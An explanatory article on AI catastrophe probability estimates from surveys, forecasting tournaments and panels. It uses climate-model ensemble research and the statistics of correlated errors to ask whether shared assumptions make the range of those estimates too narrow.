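# Do shared assumptions make the range of AI catastrophe estimates too narrow?

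## What are AI catastrophe estimates, and how far apart are they?

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or mass death. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". Thousands of researchers and forecasters have given estimates, which range from 0 to above 99 percent. Some argue that even this range understates the uncertainty, because the people who gave the estimates may have read the same arguments, started from the same assumptions and learned from one another. If so, they could all be wrong in the same direction, by an amount that cannot be inferred from how much they disagree. Judging this argument requires knowing what the numbers mean, who gave them and which question each person was answering.

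### What the numbers mean

Each estimate is a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person expects something to happen. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has ever happened and the worst forms could happen only once. A person who says "5 percent" means roughly that $5 would be a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe occurs. The ticket is hypothetical, since nobody could collect on it after human extinction.

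The lack of a count also makes the numbers hard to check. It should rain on about 30 percent of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and a year of records will show whether it did. A single forecast of a single event can't be checked this way. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, someone who said 0.4 percent will look slightly better than someone who said 30 percent, but the outcome will not refute either of them.

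Published estimates come from several sources. Some people state a number in an interview, a book or a post, sometimes without giving an argument for it. Survey researchers put a fixed question to hundreds or thousands of people, who may spend a minute on it. Participants in forecasting tournaments work for weeks or months, write out their reasons and compete for rewards. Organisers of standing panels question the same group at regular intervals to track how opinions change.

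### A survey, a tournament and a panel

The largest set of answers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In that survey, conducted in autumn 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of these answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and that the full range was 0 to 100 percent.

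Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey, and those who didn't may think differently. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, at least 95 percent of participants answered each of the two types of question that mention extinction, and the wording each participant received was chosen at random. The complaint that only a handful of participants answered the extinction questions is therefore wrong.

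A year earlier, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The others were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar describes four stages in which participants first made forecasts and then refined them in teams, with prizes for well-argued written reasons. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecasts and also scored points for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say.

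The two groups ended far apart on the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct or cut the world population below 5,000 by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters and 3 percent among 29 AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because any embarrassing feedback on the long-range questions was decades away.

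The disagreement may also have more mundane explanations. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants described slow exchanges in comment threads with mostly anonymous team-mates. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details of the original forecast were hard to remember. Another commenter said that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. A better format might have produced more agreement. Later results haven't settled which group deserves more trust, because accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

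The institute also runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked panelists how likely they thought an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered under two assumptions about AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 under slow progress, and 1, 5 and 10 percent under rapid progress.

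Each of these estimates assumes a particular scenario, so a reader who wants an overall probability of catastrophe has to decide how likely each scenario is. Giving the two scenarios equal odds, and ignoring everything in between, yields about 6 percent by 2100. Two people who agree on how dangerous each scenario is could still publish very different totals if they disagree about the speed of AI progress.

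### The extremes

Some individuals have given estimates far more extreme than any of these medians. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the probability at 99.9 percent or more within the next hundred years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said more than 95 percent, and the physicist Max Tegmark has said more than 90 percent. At the other end, the investor Marc Andreessen said 0 percent in 2024. That same year, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said less than 0.01 percent and considered AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed for a number in 2021, gave 0.00002 percent by 2070.

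Lists of this kind leave out people who decline to give a number, and sceptics seem to decline more often. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He argues that current systems improve some of their own parts under human direction, which is far from self-sustaining improvement. He gives no percentage, so no average of published estimates includes him.

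Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers, and its median answer was in the 40-to-60-percent band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, the question differed slightly in wording and format, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Even so, a tenfold difference between the medians is a reason not to treat any one group's figure as what informed people think.

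### How much of the spread comes from the question

The spread of a set of estimates is how far they differ from one another. Some of the spread in AI catastrophe estimates exists because people were answering different questions, not because they disagreed.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 5% |
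| Extinction, or population below 5,000 | 2100 | 88 superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or population below 5,000 | 2100 | 29 AI experts (2022) | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 88 superforecasters (2022) | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 30 AI experts (2022) | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, slow AI progress | 2100 | panel experts (2026) | 2% |
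| More than 10% of people die within five years, rapid AI progress | 2100 | panel experts (2026) | 10% |

In the tournament, the experts' median estimate was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was more than five times as high. These differences are not much smaller than the eightfold gap between the two groups on extinction, which has attracted far more comment. Changing the outcome can also have a larger effect. On the panel that gave between 1 and 5 percent for mass death by 2050, the median expert gave 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by that year.

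Estimates differ partly because studies define "catastrophe" differently. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and rated 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic within five years, far above the panel's 0.08 to 1 percent by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts' threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can exceed the financial threshold.

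One person may give different estimates for different outcomes. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50 percent that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 percent for human extinction. Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade. A month later Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50 percent on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which man is more worried. In a follow-up to the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent once they assumed that AI able to replace human labour at low cost would exist by 2070. The experts raised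 theirs from 2 to 6 percent.

The wording of a question affects estimates in ways that differences in meaning cannot explain. Grace and colleagues asked 661 randomly chosen respondents a narrower version of the question, in which the extinction or disempowerment had to result from human inability to control advanced AI. This group's median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. A third random group was asked a question with a 100-year limit, and its median was 5 percent, the same as with no limit.

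Estimates still differ widely when forecasters answer the same question. In the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date and had four months to compare reasons, but their medians differed by a factor of eight. Individual answers within each group were much further apart than that.

### Differences below 1 percent

Most of this spread is invisible on an ordinary chart of percentages. Half the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent or less for AI extinction by 2100, so on an axis from 0 to 100 they form a single clump at the bottom, even though their estimates differ widely. In the tournament's public data, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Even Thorstad's 0.00002 percent would not place him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Excluding seven people who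 answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates from superforecasters and domain experts combined ran from about one in a million to 37 percent.

The relative differences are even larger for near dates. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001 percent and the AI experts' was 0.02 percent. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', though the two differ by only about 0.02 percentage points. Individual AI experts' estimates for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For 2100, all but two of the experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

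The usual way to compare such numbers is to convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, 4.6 at 99 percent, −4.6 at 1 percent and −9.2 at 0.01 percent, so 0.01 percent is as far from 1 percent as 50 is from 99. On this scale a range from 1 to 99 percent covers 9.2 units. The middle 90 percent of the tournament's non-zero answers covers about 13, so a range can be wider than 1 to 99 percent. Differences between small probabilities also matter in practice. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million.

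People may not mean these small numbers literally. When the institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100, the median was 5 percent among those who had to answer with a percentage, and 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds and were shown examples of very rare events. Grace and colleagues treat this result as a caution for their own survey, though they expect expertise and numerical training to reduce the effect. Some of the spread below 1 percent is probably due to differences in how people write down "very unlikely".

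### Spread, dependence and shared error

Suppose a family sets five clocks by the hall clock, which is 20 minutes slow. A week later, at 9:20, the five clocks show 8:58, 8:59, 9:00, 9:01 and 9:03. Someone who took this five-minute spread as the measure of uncertainty would conclude that the time is within a few minutes of 9:00. The clocks show dependence, which means they tend to be wrong in the same direction because they share a source. Estimates can also share a method or an assumption. The 20 minutes are the shared error, the part of the error that all the clocks have in common. Averaging the clocks does not remove it, and neither does adding a sixth clock set by the one in the hall.

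Now suppose two of the clocks have worn springs, so that one shows 7:00 and another 11:00. The spread has grown to four hours, and nobody would call these clocks too similar, but each is still 20 minutes behind where it would otherwise be. Similarly, people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe could disagree enormously about some things and share a mistake about others. Nobody can detect a shared mistake from the spread alone, whether it is narrow or wide. They would need either an independent reading of the time or some knowledge of how people set the clocks. Climate scientists, whose models share code and ideas, have had some of both kinds of evidence.

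## What did climate scientists learn about models that share code and assumptions?

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and sea ice. It divides them into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, many more than 100 kilometres across, and calculates how air, water and heat move between the boxes in short time steps over decades or centuries of simulated time. Some of its equations express established physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. But clouds and ocean eddies are usually much smaller than a box, so the model can't simulate them directly. Modellers instead use approximate formulas, called parametrisations, to estimate the combined effect of these small processes from the average conditions in each box. There are several defensible ways to write a formula for clouds, and the choice can change how much warming the model predicts.

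Modellers who are unsure which numbers to put into a formula can run the same model many times with different numbers. That won't help if the formula itself is wrong or the model leaves out a process that matters. Doubt about whether the model has the right form is called structural uncertainty. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) gives it as the main reason for comparing models from different research centres.

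Researchers can also average models, in the hope that one model's errors will cancel another's. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, says the average should outperform the individual models to the extent that their errors are independent.

### An ensemble of whoever takes part

In 1990 atmospheric modellers agreed on a standard experiment for every centre to run, so that differences in the results would come from the models rather than the set-up. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) extended the idea to models that couple the atmosphere and ocean. In its second phase, each model simulated carbon dioxide rising by 1 percent a year. The third phase, CMIP3, gathered simulations of the twentieth century and of several possible futures for the IPCC's 2007 report. Knutti, Furrer and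 colleagues count 23 CMIP3 models, from 16 institutions in 11 countries, in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2009). CMIP5 and CMIP6 later included more models.

Climate scientists call such a collection an ensemble of opportunity, meaning that it contains whatever models are available rather than models chosen to cover the range of possibilities. Tebaldi and Knutti explain that the organisers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, and that a centre's decision to take part depends on its interest, funding and computing time. The next round may include different models and so produce a different range of projections, even if nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

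Knutti and colleagues found that CMIP3 projections of global temperature in 2100 seemed more uncertain under two lower-emissions scenarios than under a high-emissions one, even though uncertainty should grow with the amount of warming. But fewer models had run the high-emissions scenario. Among the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower scenarios were much narrower.

Nobody sets out to sample the extremes. Most centres submit only their best model. Tebaldi and Knutti write that once its output fits the observations, centres rarely look for other settings that would fit the past equally well but project a different future. Knutti (2007) described the ensemble as a "collection of best guesses", more likely to understate the uncertainty than to overstate it. Scientists may also leave out the extreme models that do get built. While writing the IPCC's 2001 assessment, they discarded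 two models because they showed very large warming.

Published AI catastrophe estimates are also an ensemble of opportunity, because nobody recruits forecasters to fill gaps in the range. The extremes are better represented than in climate modelling, perhaps because climate models have to reproduce a century of measurements, while a forecaster who says 0.00002 or 99.9 percent faces no such test.

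### Averaging stops helping after about ten models

If the models' errors were independent, averaging four models would halve the typical error, and averaging 100 would cut it to a tenth. Knutti and colleagues tested this on present-day surface temperature, one of the best-measured quantities in climate science. They compared each model's average local temperatures for 1980 to 1999 with a reconstruction based on observations, then averaged random groups of models and measured how the error changed with group size.

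The error of the average fell considerably as models were added, up to about five, and hardly at all after ten. With 22 models, it was still two to three times as large as it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The researchers calculated that about half of the typical error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality. Averaging also reduced the largest errors least. Many of these came from known weaknesses of coarse grids, which blur mountain ranges and the narrow strips of coast where cold water rises from the deep.

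A mistake in the observations would look the same as an error common to every model, which is a problem for quantities such as rainfall and radiation. For temperature, Knutti and colleagues judged the observations too accurate for this to explain the result, so the models did tend to be too warm or too cold in the same places. The error maps of two models from the same institution, or of two versions of one model, had correlations as high as 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

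Tebaldi and Knutti listed several reasons to expect climate models to share errors. The models use similar grids, so they miss the same small processes. Many ocean models use the same formula for the mixing caused by eddies. Modellers adjust their formulas to the same observations, so a flaw in the data can enter all of the models. Some centres borrow whole components, such as another group's ocean model, to avoid writing their own.

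### Twenty-four models, or eight, or four

A natural measure of this kind of dependence is the effective number, which is the number of fully independent estimates that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit attempt to calculate it for an ensemble of climate models. They used 24 CMIP3 models and 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover, wind and the saltiness of the sea surface. They mapped each model's errors for each quantity by subtracting the observed climate of 1979 to 1999 from the simulated one.

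The models' error maps had much in common. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a model's errors and the average error map of all the models ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from each map before counting, to see whether the models also resembled one another in other ways.

One of their two methods starts from a table with a row and a column for each model, in which every cell holds the correlation between two models' error maps. A standard calculation breaks the table down into separate patterns of error. It gives each pattern a number, called an eigenvalue and written λ, for how much of the models' variation follows that pattern. If 24 models err in 24 unrelated ways, the eigenvalues are all equal. If the models all err in exactly the same way, one eigenvalue accounts for everything and the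 others are zero. The effective number is the square of the eigenvalues' sum, divided by the sum of their squares:

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₂₄)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₂₄²)

For two models with unrelated errors, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and the formula gives 4/2, or 2 effective models. If the errors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the formula gives 4/4, or 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives 4/2.5, or 1.6.

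The 24 models had an effective number of about 7.5 by this method, averaged over all the quantities. A second method, which uses the correlations between errors at distant places, gave about 9. When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in the maps, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 to 4. Twelve of the models supplied about 75 percent of the information in all 24, and the researchers estimated that a 25th would add 1 to 1.5 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the models had been independent.

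Most of the similarity that Pennell and Reichler measured was spread across the whole ensemble. Nine pairs of models were unusually similar, and the two models in each pair came from the same centre or had code in common. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped one model from each of six such pairs, the effective number of models rose by less than 10 percent.

Some of the similarity between the models' errors may be due to chance rather than dependence. Pennell and Reichler noticed that quantities with smooth, large-scale errors, such as the temperature high in the atmosphere, gave low effective numbers, while patchy ones such as rainfall gave higher ones. Smooth error maps can differ in fewer independent ways, so two models developed independently could produce similar maps by chance. If the errors could vary in only ten independent ways, for example, the eigenvalue formula would give 24 fully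 independent models an effective number of about 7.

In *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (2011), James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, then climate scientists at a Japanese research institute, counted the independent ways in which the CMIP3 models differ. They found 3.4 for air pressure, 4.6 for surface temperature and 7.5 for rainfall. A small sample of models always gives a lower count than the full range of models people could have built in the same way. They concluded that the ensemble was far from saturated and that more models would reveal further differences. An effective number of 7.5 is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. The drop to 3 or 4 is harder to attribute to chance, because it comes from an error that nearly all the models make in the same direction.

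### Family trees

Tracing which models descend from which gives more direct evidence of dependence. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies that looked for signs of descent in the models' output. In 2011, Masson and Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, and the resulting family tree matched what was known about shared components. In 2018, Boé counted the major components, such as the atmosphere or the sea ice, that each pair of models had in common, and found that even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer.

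In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma (2023) used published descriptions to trace the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and found that they belonged to 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024), these similarities include how much warming the models project.

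Because many models share code, a list of 114 contains far fewer than 114 separate attempts to simulate the climate. A code genealogy can still miss much of the dependence between them. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) points out that modellers collaborate, read one another's papers, learned from the same textbooks and buy similar computers. At the time, no centre had enough computing power to simulate individual clouds over the whole globe for a century, so every centre had to approximate them. Two models could share all of these limits without having a line of code in common, which would explain why Pennell and Reichler gained so little by removing close relatives. Similarly, discarding forecasters who openly adopt somebody else's number might not be enough to make the remaining estimates independent.

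### Does dependence make the spread too narrow?

Many climate scientists thought that shared assumptions made the range of model results too narrow. Stainforth and colleagues argued that the spread of an ensemble of models reflects only the uncertainties that somebody has explored. In one project, researchers ran 408 versions of a single climate model with different settings. With twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. The project had tried only some of the possible settings, and no version included processes that the original model lacked. Stainforth and colleagues expected further experiments to widen the range, so they called it "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". They compared the danger of overlooking an uncertainty to that facing a lifelong driver in Spain who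 visits South Africa expecting different speed limits, but to whom it may never occur that the cars will be on the left.

Tebaldi and Knutti reached a similar conclusion about climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if carbon dioxide doubles. The models available in 2007 put it between about 2.0 and 4.5 °C. Other studies, using simpler models and evidence from past and present climates, found a substantial probability that it was above 4.5 °C, perhaps as high as 6 °C or more. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) considered the spread of model results most likely too small because the models shared defects, and calculated how much to widen it for a given degree of correlation.

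Annan and Hargreaves argued in a 2010 paper that their colleagues had a mistaken idea of how a good ensemble behaves. Annan explained in *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a post on the blog julesandjames, that other researchers had expected the models to be scattered evenly around the truth. When the models' average failed to converge on the observations, those researchers took this as a sign that the ensemble was biased and too narrow.

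Annan thought the expectation was absurd. If it were correct, scientists could make almost perfect predictions just by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate. Each model's estimate would also be as likely to be too high as too low, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses rarely produce fewer than six heads or more than 14, so with 20 models the truth would almost certainly lie among the middle estimates. By this logic, scientists could already be 90 percent confident that climate sensitivity was between 2.7 and 3.4 °C, which nobody believed.

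Annan thinks it more reasonable to hope that the truth looks like one more member of the ensemble, somewhere within the range but not necessarily in the middle. Applying this assumption to the same models gave a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C.

Models can share an error without their spread being too narrow. In a made-up example, five models put a region's average temperature at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 °C, and thermometers there show 13.5 °C. Four of the models are too cold, and the average of all five is 1.5 degrees too low, but the true temperature is still inside their range. If the thermometers showed 17 °C, the models would again share an error, but their spread would also be too narrow.

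Much of the evidence for dependence could also arise if the truth were like one more member of the ensemble. Every model's error would then include the distance between the truth and the centre of the ensemble, so any two models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. For 24 such models, the eigenvalue formula gives an effective number of about 3.6. This is within the range that Pennell and Reichler found when they kept the common error in, even though the spread in this case is exactly as wide as it should be. Averaging any number of these models would still leave about 70 percent of the typical error. Knutti and colleagues found that only about half remained, which suggests that the real climate was closer to the middle of the ensemble than a typical model was.

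### Testing the spread against observations

Annan and Hargreaves tested whether the models' spread was too narrow or too wide with a rank histogram, a tool from weather forecasting. At each location, they ranked the observed value among the models' values. If the observations and the models' values came from the same distribution, the observation would occupy every rank about equally often. It would fall above or below every model too often if the spread were too narrow, and near the middle too often if the spread were too wide.

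For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the observations were distributed fairly evenly among the positions, with a slight bulge in the middle. The spread was, if anything, a little too wide. CMIP5 later gave much the same result. Ensembles made by changing the settings of a single model often fail the test because they are too narrow, so the test can detect that problem. Models with different structures seem to produce a range of behaviour that a single structure cannot, even when their developers share a scientific background.

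Modellers had spent years adjusting their models to fit today's climate, which weakens this result. A spread that covers present temperatures may not cover the response to more carbon dioxide. Knutti and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model reproduced present temperatures and how much warming it projected. Annan acknowledged in the julesandjames post that the test didn't show the models' predictions to be good, only that the available evidence gave no particular reason to worry about the spread. Annan and Hargreaves also cite simulations of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, which modellers had not used for tuning, and report that the ensemble still fitted the evidence fairly well.

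Neither argument fully answers the other. Stainforth and colleagues worried about processes that no model contained, and a comparison with today's weather might not reveal them. But a spread isn't necessarily too narrow just because the models are related. The CMIP3 models were related, and their spread passed the test. No corresponding test is available for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which concern a single event.

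### When the ensemble was wider than the evidence

The CMIP6 models, whose results began to appear in 2019, gave climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC judged that the true value was likely (at least a two-in-three chance) to be between 2.5 and 4.0 °C, and very likely (at least a nine-in-ten chance) to be between 2 and 5 °C. The models' range was wider than both of these, whereas the usual complaint is that model ranges are too narrow.

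The full range of any ensemble will usually be wider than an interval meant to have a two-in-three chance of containing the true value, so comparing the two needs some care. But the models' sensitivities were also distributed differently. Of the first 27 models with reported results, ten had a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, well beyond the top of the IPCC's likely range.

Clouds account for most of the increase at the high end. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In many of the new models, these clouds shrank or thinned more as the world warmed, especially over the oceans outside the tropics, letting in more heat. The IPCC set its range by combining studies of individual processes such as cloud formation with the warming measured since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates, instead of relying on the spread of the models as it had before. Some of the most sensitive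 models had simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded.

Shared code may have contributed to the difference in climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Kuma found that giving less weight to models from large families partly reconciled the two. If a family with unusually high sensitivity includes many models, high values will look more common than they would in a balanced sample. Dependence between models can therefore exaggerate one end of a range as well as narrow it.

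Scientists judged the spread of the models' estimates by comparing it with evidence from outside the ensemble. In 2007 the ensemble looked too narrow, because the models' estimates stopped at 4.5 °C while other studies allowed for much higher values. By 2021 some models gave estimates well above 4.5 °C and the other evidence supported a narrower range than before, so the ensemble looked too wide.

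### When models ought to agree

Abramowitz and colleagues argue that similarity between two models isn't always a defect. All the models are supposed to describe the same planet, so they should agree wherever the observations are good enough to settle how a process works. Models that share the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, need not be counted as dependent for that reason. Agreement is a problem when it goes beyond the evidence, for instance when many models use the same cloud formula although the observations would allow several others.

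This makes dependence harder to measure than a count of shared code or similar results would suggest. Two models with different cloud formulas may give the same answer because clouds hardly matter to the question, or because the models' errors happen to cancel. Tebaldi and Knutti describe models that differed a good deal over the separate effects of aerosols, tiny particles in the air that mostly cool the planet, but much less over the total effect. Many also matched the observed warming of the twentieth century, which a model with a high climate sensitivity can do if its aerosols cool strongly or its oceans absorb a lot of heat. The measurements justified agreement about the total warming but did not settle its causes, and the same models' projections for the twenty-first century diverged substantially.

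Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to call two models independent or dependent as a whole. Two models can be independent for one question but not for another, because different parts of the models matter for different questions.

The same distinction applies to people who estimate the risk from AI. If two forecasters both assume that AI systems have improved rapidly, they can check that assumption, and rejecting it wouldn't make either of them more accurate. They might also both assume that a highly capable AI would try to gain power, or that governments would react in time to stop it. Existing evidence leaves room for doubt about both of these assumptions, so the forecasters' agreement on either one would support it much less than if they had reached it independently.

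## How can a shared error stay hidden when estimates differ?

The hall clock was 20 minutes slow, and each of the five clocks set by it had also drifted by a few minutes of its own or kept perfect time. The same split works for any estimate:

estimate = truth + c + e

Here c is the shared error and e is the private error, which differs between forecasters. For the clocks at 9:20, c was −20 minutes and the values of e were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 minutes. For an AI catastrophe estimate, "truth" can stand for the probability someone would assign after weighing all the available evidence correctly, though it is debatable whether a one-off event has a true probability. The model assumes that shared and private errors are unrelated and that each averages zero over many questions.

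### Why the spread leaves out the shared error

The usual measure of spread is the variance. It is the sum of each estimate's squared distance from the group's average, divided by one less than the number of estimates. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the average.

The average of the estimates equals the truth, plus c, plus the average of the private errors. Subtracting this from a single estimate gives:

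estimate − average = e − average of the e's

The truth and the shared error c cancel, so the variance depends only on the private errors. Its expected value is Var(e), the variance of those errors. For the five clocks, the variance is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1.9 minutes. The variance would still be 3.7 if the hall clock had been exactly right or three hours slow.

Subtracting the truth from the average shows how wrong the average is. What remains is c plus the average of the private errors. Averaging n unrelated private errors divides their variance by n, because some are too high and others too low. But every estimate contains the same c, so averaging does nothing to it:

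error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(e)/n

Although c is a single number on any one question, its variance, Var(c), describes how large the shared error tends to be over many questions, or how large it might plausibly be on a question that nobody can answer yet.

Most headline figures for AI catastrophe are medians rather than averages, but taking the median does not remove the shared error c. If every estimate moves by the same amount, the median moves by that amount too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that the same is true of a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers.

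### How many independent forecasters is a group worth?

The share of a typical forecaster's error variance that comes from the shared error is:

r = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e))

This is also the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. It is 0 if forecasters share no error and 1 if they all make identical errors.

Now imagine m forecasters who are individually just as accurate but share no error at all. The error variance of their average would be (Var(c) + Var(e))/m. The effective number is the m that makes this equal to the error variance of the real group's average, Var(c) + Var(e)/n. Solving for m gives (Var(c) + Var(e)) / (Var(c) + Var(e)/n), which simplifies to:

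effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this kind of equivalence and called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however large n is. If r is 0.5, a million forecasters count as fewer than two independent ones. If r is 0.1, the 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 percent count as just under ten.

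When the correlation r is 0.5, a group of 24 has an effective number of 1.920, and a 25th member raises it to 1.923. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the formula's result as surprising: an extra correlated expert contributes "usually very little". According to *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), the simple average is already the best weighted combination when all experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, so weighting them differently doesn't get round this limit.

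By Clemen and Winkler's formula, 24 estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The formula Pennell and Reichler used for climate models gives 3.6. Their formula counts the distinct ways in which the models' errors vary, while Clemen and Winkler's measures how accurate the average is, which is closer to what someone reading a median estimate of AI risk wants to know.

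Small correlations matter more in large groups. In a group of 24, the shared error adds as much variance to the average as all the private errors combined once r reaches 0.04. In a group of 1,321, an r of less than 0.001 is enough. Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of what that kind of person thinks, but it soon stops bringing the average much closer to the truth.

### Twenty-four forecasters centred on 10 percent

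Suppose 24 people estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. In log-odds, their estimates average −2.2, which corresponds to 10 percent, and have a standard deviation of 2. This is a wide spread, since the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from 1.5 to 45 percent.

If r = 0, the standard deviation of the average's error is 2/√24, or 0.41. The range within one standard deviation of the average is then about 7 to 14 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, such a range contains the truth about two-thirds of the time.

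If r = 0.5, the shared error and the private errors each have a variance of 4. The error of the average then has a variance of 4 + 4/24, or 4.17, and a standard deviation of 2.04. The band now runs from about 1.4 to 46 percent, although the 24 people gave the same answers as before.

| r | Effective number of 24 forecasters | Uncertainty of the average (log-odds) | One standard deviation either side of 10% |
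|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.41 | 7% to 14% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.08 | 3.6% to 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.04 | 1.4% to 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.02 | 0.2% to 86% |

The visible spread is the same in every row, so a higher r means each forecaster is less accurate than the spread suggests. At r = 0.5, the typical individual error is 2.8 units rather than 2.

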